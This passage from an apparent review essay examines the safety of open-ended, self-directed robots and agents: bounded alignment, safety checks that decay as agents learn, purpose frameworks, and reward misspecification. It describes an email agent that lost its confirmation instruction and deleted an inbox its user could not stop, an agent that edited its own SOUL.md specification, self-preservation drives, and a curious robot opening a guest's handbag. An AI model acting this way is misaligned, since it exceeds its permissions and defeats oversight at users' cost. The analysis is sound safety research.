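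Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that an agent cannot be both free and fully controlled, even in principle. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant will constantly meet situations that nobody planned for. To be useful, it needs autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and its own motivation, and he argues that each of these also gives it the means to disobey or deceive. He adds that any generally intelligent agent will need internal drives like those of animals, including curiosity and self-preservation, and that what it learns over a long life could wear away the good behaviour its makers gave it. He thinks the best we can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning that the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and that we should expect no more of it than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals.

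Minai is probably right that perfect control is too much to ask, but his comparison with people is weak. These agents should be held to a higher standard than people because he expects them to out-think humans and to keep learning for far longer than a human lifetime. "Almost always" may also be too weak a standard. A robot that takes 1,000 actions a day and behaves acceptably in 99.9% of them does something unacceptable about once a day, which could be as minor as interrupting a conversation or as serious as giving a wrong dose of medicine.

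His claim about drives is also open to doubt. Animals need self-preservation because nobody repairs or recharges them. A robot with an attentive owner might need much less, and the curious agents in simulation explored without any such drive. The remaining part of his argument is that a capable agent may protect itself as a means to other goals, even if nobody built in a drive to do so.

### How long does a safety check last?

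Sheth and colleagues adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and draw a more cautious conclusion from it. They accept that open-ended systems could be very useful, but want researchers to deal with the risks before anyone deploys them widely. Hughes and colleagues want work on safety and open-endedness to proceed together, so the two groups disagree mostly about timing.

The central argument concerns testing. An inspector normally tests a product once and approves it, on the assumption that the product will stay much the same. An open-ended agent keeps producing new behaviour, and Sheth and colleagues say that a safety check fails over time when

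estimated risk of an earlier behaviour ≤ limit, and estimated risk of a later behaviour > limit

Suppose inspectors watch a household robot for 500 hours in its first month, when it can open drawers but cannot turn a key. It does nothing dangerous and passes. By the fourth month it has learned to use keys. However carefully the inspectors watched, they could not have learned what the robot would do once it could unlock a cabinet.

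The formula describes this kind of failure but does not prove that it must happen. Novelty makes behaviour harder to predict, but unpredictable behaviour is not necessarily harmful. For example, an agent that composes ever stranger tunes may never hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment, and that one has to add some measure of human values.

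Another problem with the formula is that both estimates use what the inspectors know at the time of the check, so it describes a case in which they can already tell that the later behaviour will be too risky. A more worrying case is one in which both estimates are low because the inspectors cannot imagine what the robot will learn to do. The verbal argument covers that case and supports the recommendation to keep testing as the agent changes.

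The cited incidents are less convincing as evidence about self-chosen goals. In one, an OpenClaw agent working through a user's email had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program condensed the earlier text and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. This shows that long-running agents can lose the instructions that limit them, but the agent was pursuing the user's task, not a goal of its own.

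Critics object that heavy caution could delay valuable discoveries, or that no constraint on such systems will hold anyway. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict open-ended research in general. In art or games, a designer can allow a lot of exploration with weak safeguards. In robotics or drug discovery, they would limit exploration until oversight improves. They suggest, for example, lightweight automatic monitors that pass doubtful cases to people, and a limit on how much an agent's products may change from one step to the next. Such a limit would give inspectors time to keep up, but it would slow discovery.

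### Purposes, needs and missions

In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose a way to direct a robot without listing its goals. People give the robot a human purpose, which states what they want it to do, learn or avoid in terms that apply anywhere, such as "sort fruit into containers". The robot then works out specific goals that serve this purpose in a particular place. In one kitchen, the goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

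For this to work, the robot needs its own internal version of the purpose. An earlier version of the framework called these desires, and the 2025 revision mostly calls them robot purposes. Some are needs, which the designer hardwires, such as keeping the battery charged, avoiding harm to people, or being curious. Others are missions, which the robot learns after it leaves the factory, for instance from a user's spoken request. The robot may also create missions for itself as steps towards those it already has.

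Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem of directing the robot into four parts:

- matching the robot's purposes to the human ones
- deciding between purposes when they compete
- turning a purpose into goals for a particular place
- learning the skills to reach those goals

How well a robot has served a purpose depends on the kind of purpose. For "throw away the rotten fruit", one reliable method is enough. For "learn to handle fruit", the user will choose the tasks later, so the robot should be good at as many as possible. Suppose there are ten fruit tasks, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and never at the rest. Its score is 0.9 for the first kind of purpose, where only its best task counts, and 0.36 for the second, where the score is the average over all ten tasks.

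When purposes compete, the robot can add them up:

total utility = sum over purposes of (priority × utility of the present situation for that purpose)

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot that has a hardwired need for energy, with priority 2, and a mission to keep a person company in the daytime, with priority 10. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1 and charging a nearly empty battery has a utility of 3. Multiplying utility by priority makes the visit worth 10 and charging worth 6, so the robot visits the person until its battery runs out. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5. Charging a nearly empty battery is now worth more than a visit, 6 compared with 5, so the robot charges when its battery is low and visits the person at other times. In the same scenario, the robot disturbs the person's sleep on its way to the charger, so the user also gives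 night visits a negative utility.

The user corrects this robot after seeing it misbehave, which is acceptable if the result is a flat battery but much less so if it is a house fire. Baldassarre and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement in which safety purposes always take priority over all others. A weighted sum cannot guarantee this. For example, if curiosity has a priority of 1 and the contents of a handbag offer a curiosity reward of 4.6, the robot will still open the handbag despite a penalty of 4.

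Matching the robot's purposes to the human ones is the hardest part. The framework counts them as aligned when the same states of the world satisfy both the human's goal and the robot's goal, even though the two perceive the world differently. Suppose the owner wants the toys in their box, and the robot's corresponding goal is for its camera to see no toys on the floor. Having the toys in the box satisfies both goals, but having them under the sofa satisfies only the robot's, so the purposes are not aligned.

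A designer can hardwire a robot's purpose but may get it wrong. A user can describe the purpose in words, which are ambiguous, or show the robot examples of good results. Examples take time to provide and may leave out some objects, such as a sofa. Baldassarre and colleagues describe these difficulties but do not claim to solve them.

To keep the mathematics simple, the framework also treats objectives only as states to reach, and omits conditions to maintain and processes to carry out. A robot that opens the guest's bag, looks inside and closes it again leaves everything as it was, so the final state doesn't reveal the intrusion. The designer could give the state "bag open" a negative utility, but would have to anticipate the problem.

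### What researchers have tested

Cartoni and colleagues, who include one of the framework's main developers, built part of the framework for a simulated robot arm on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user gave a request such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picked out the relevant objects from a list of those in view. The program then started the arm near a relevant object and, while the arm explored, gave it three equally weighted rewards, for disagreement between its models, for being within 15 centimetres of the object, and for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres.

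They tested the arm on 24 goals, most of which involved pushing the blue or green cube or placing it in a box. When given a purpose, the arm did much better with the cube that matched it than two versions without a purpose. It also learned to place that cube in a box, which the other versions did not begin to learn. It lost some skill with the other cube. Each condition had only three training runs, except for one comparison system, which had nine.

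Much of the improvement may come from the hand-written reward for lifting, since an arm that can lift a cube has already learned much of what it needs to put the cube in a box. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of starting near the right object. The results show that a spoken purpose can reduce wasted practice, but the experiment measured success at tasks, and nothing on the table could be damaged.

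In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli and Santucci (2025) directed their agent with rewards from the user instead of a spoken request. The agent favoured goals that resembled states for which it had already received such a reward. In a grid world and on a real robot, this helped it collect more of the rewards that mattered to the user, especially when there were many distracting goals. The agent also continued to explore on its own.

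Older ways of restricting a curious agent deal with other parts of the problem. The table applies each of them to the guest's handbag.

| Measure | Would it keep the robot out of the bag? |
|---|---|
| Let it play only in a simulator or a safe room | Yes, until it leaves |
| Allow only actions it can probably undo | No, because it can close the bag again |
| Limit its goal space to the positions of toys | Not if it expects to find a toy in the bag |
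| Give it the purpose "learn to handle toys" | Usually, since bags become less interesting than toys |
| Forbid it to open bags, with priority over everything else | Yes, if it recognises the bag |

A simulator is the most dependable protection while a robot is learning, and most of the agents in earlier experiments never left one. But a simulator contains only the hazards that its designers included. For example, a robot that has trained only with unbreakable cups has had no reason to learn to handle real ones gently.

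Limiting exploration to actions that the robot can undo works well for preventing broken plates and falls down the stairs. It doesn't prevent harms to privacy, as the handbag example shows, and it forbids useful actions such as chopping an onion. Choosing the goal space restricts the robot's goals but does little to restrict how it pursues them, so a robot looking for a toy could still open a bag.

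Researchers have tested prohibitions less than encouragement. In one test of a prohibition, a simulated cheetah learned not to roll over, but that rule was easy to check. A rule about private bags would be harder to check, because whether a bag is private depends on who owns it and what they would mind.

### Is this just a badly written reward?

Reward misspecification occurs when an agent maximises its reward without doing what its designer wanted. The robot with the handbag is arguably a clear example, because its designer rewarded surprise and left out privacy.

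Sheth and colleagues think the concept of misspecification does not apply to open-ended systems, because these systems do not optimise a fixed, explicit objective that somebody could get wrong. They think people's values have to enter through the whole process by which the system changes, and may change as the system does. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a desire for sugar.

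Sheth and colleagues' description fits the language-model agents on the island better than it fits the playroom agent. The island agents had no reward rule while they acted, whereas the playroom agent had a fixed, explicit objective, its reward for surprise.

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its reward specifies. Hughes and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and list it among the risks of open-ended systems. For example, a robot rewarded for learning might acquire the goal of opening things, because opening things usually taught it something during training, and keep pursuing that goal after it has stopped learning from it. This could happen even if the reward rule is sound. It can also happen to an agent with an assigned task, so the problem is not specific to agents that choose their own goals.

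For most curious robots, the sceptic is right about the cause, but the usual remedy of correcting the reward works less well. When a racing program drives in circles to collect points, its designer can correct the reward and expect the correction to hold, because the game stays the same. If the designer of the household robot adds a penalty for opening handbags, the robot may open a diary instead, because that is the next most surprising thing in the house. The designer left the goals open because nobody could list them all, and nobody can list all the penalties for the same reason. A purpose such as "respect people's privacy" would cover the diary too, provided the robot understood it, so the designer still faces the problem of matching purposes.

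The agent that added instructions to its own SOUL.md file is a stronger example of something new, because it changed its specification after the author had finished writing it. Singh and colleagues' design avoids this by placing the critic where the learning component cannot alter it. The designer of a language-model agent could do much the same by making the file read-only.
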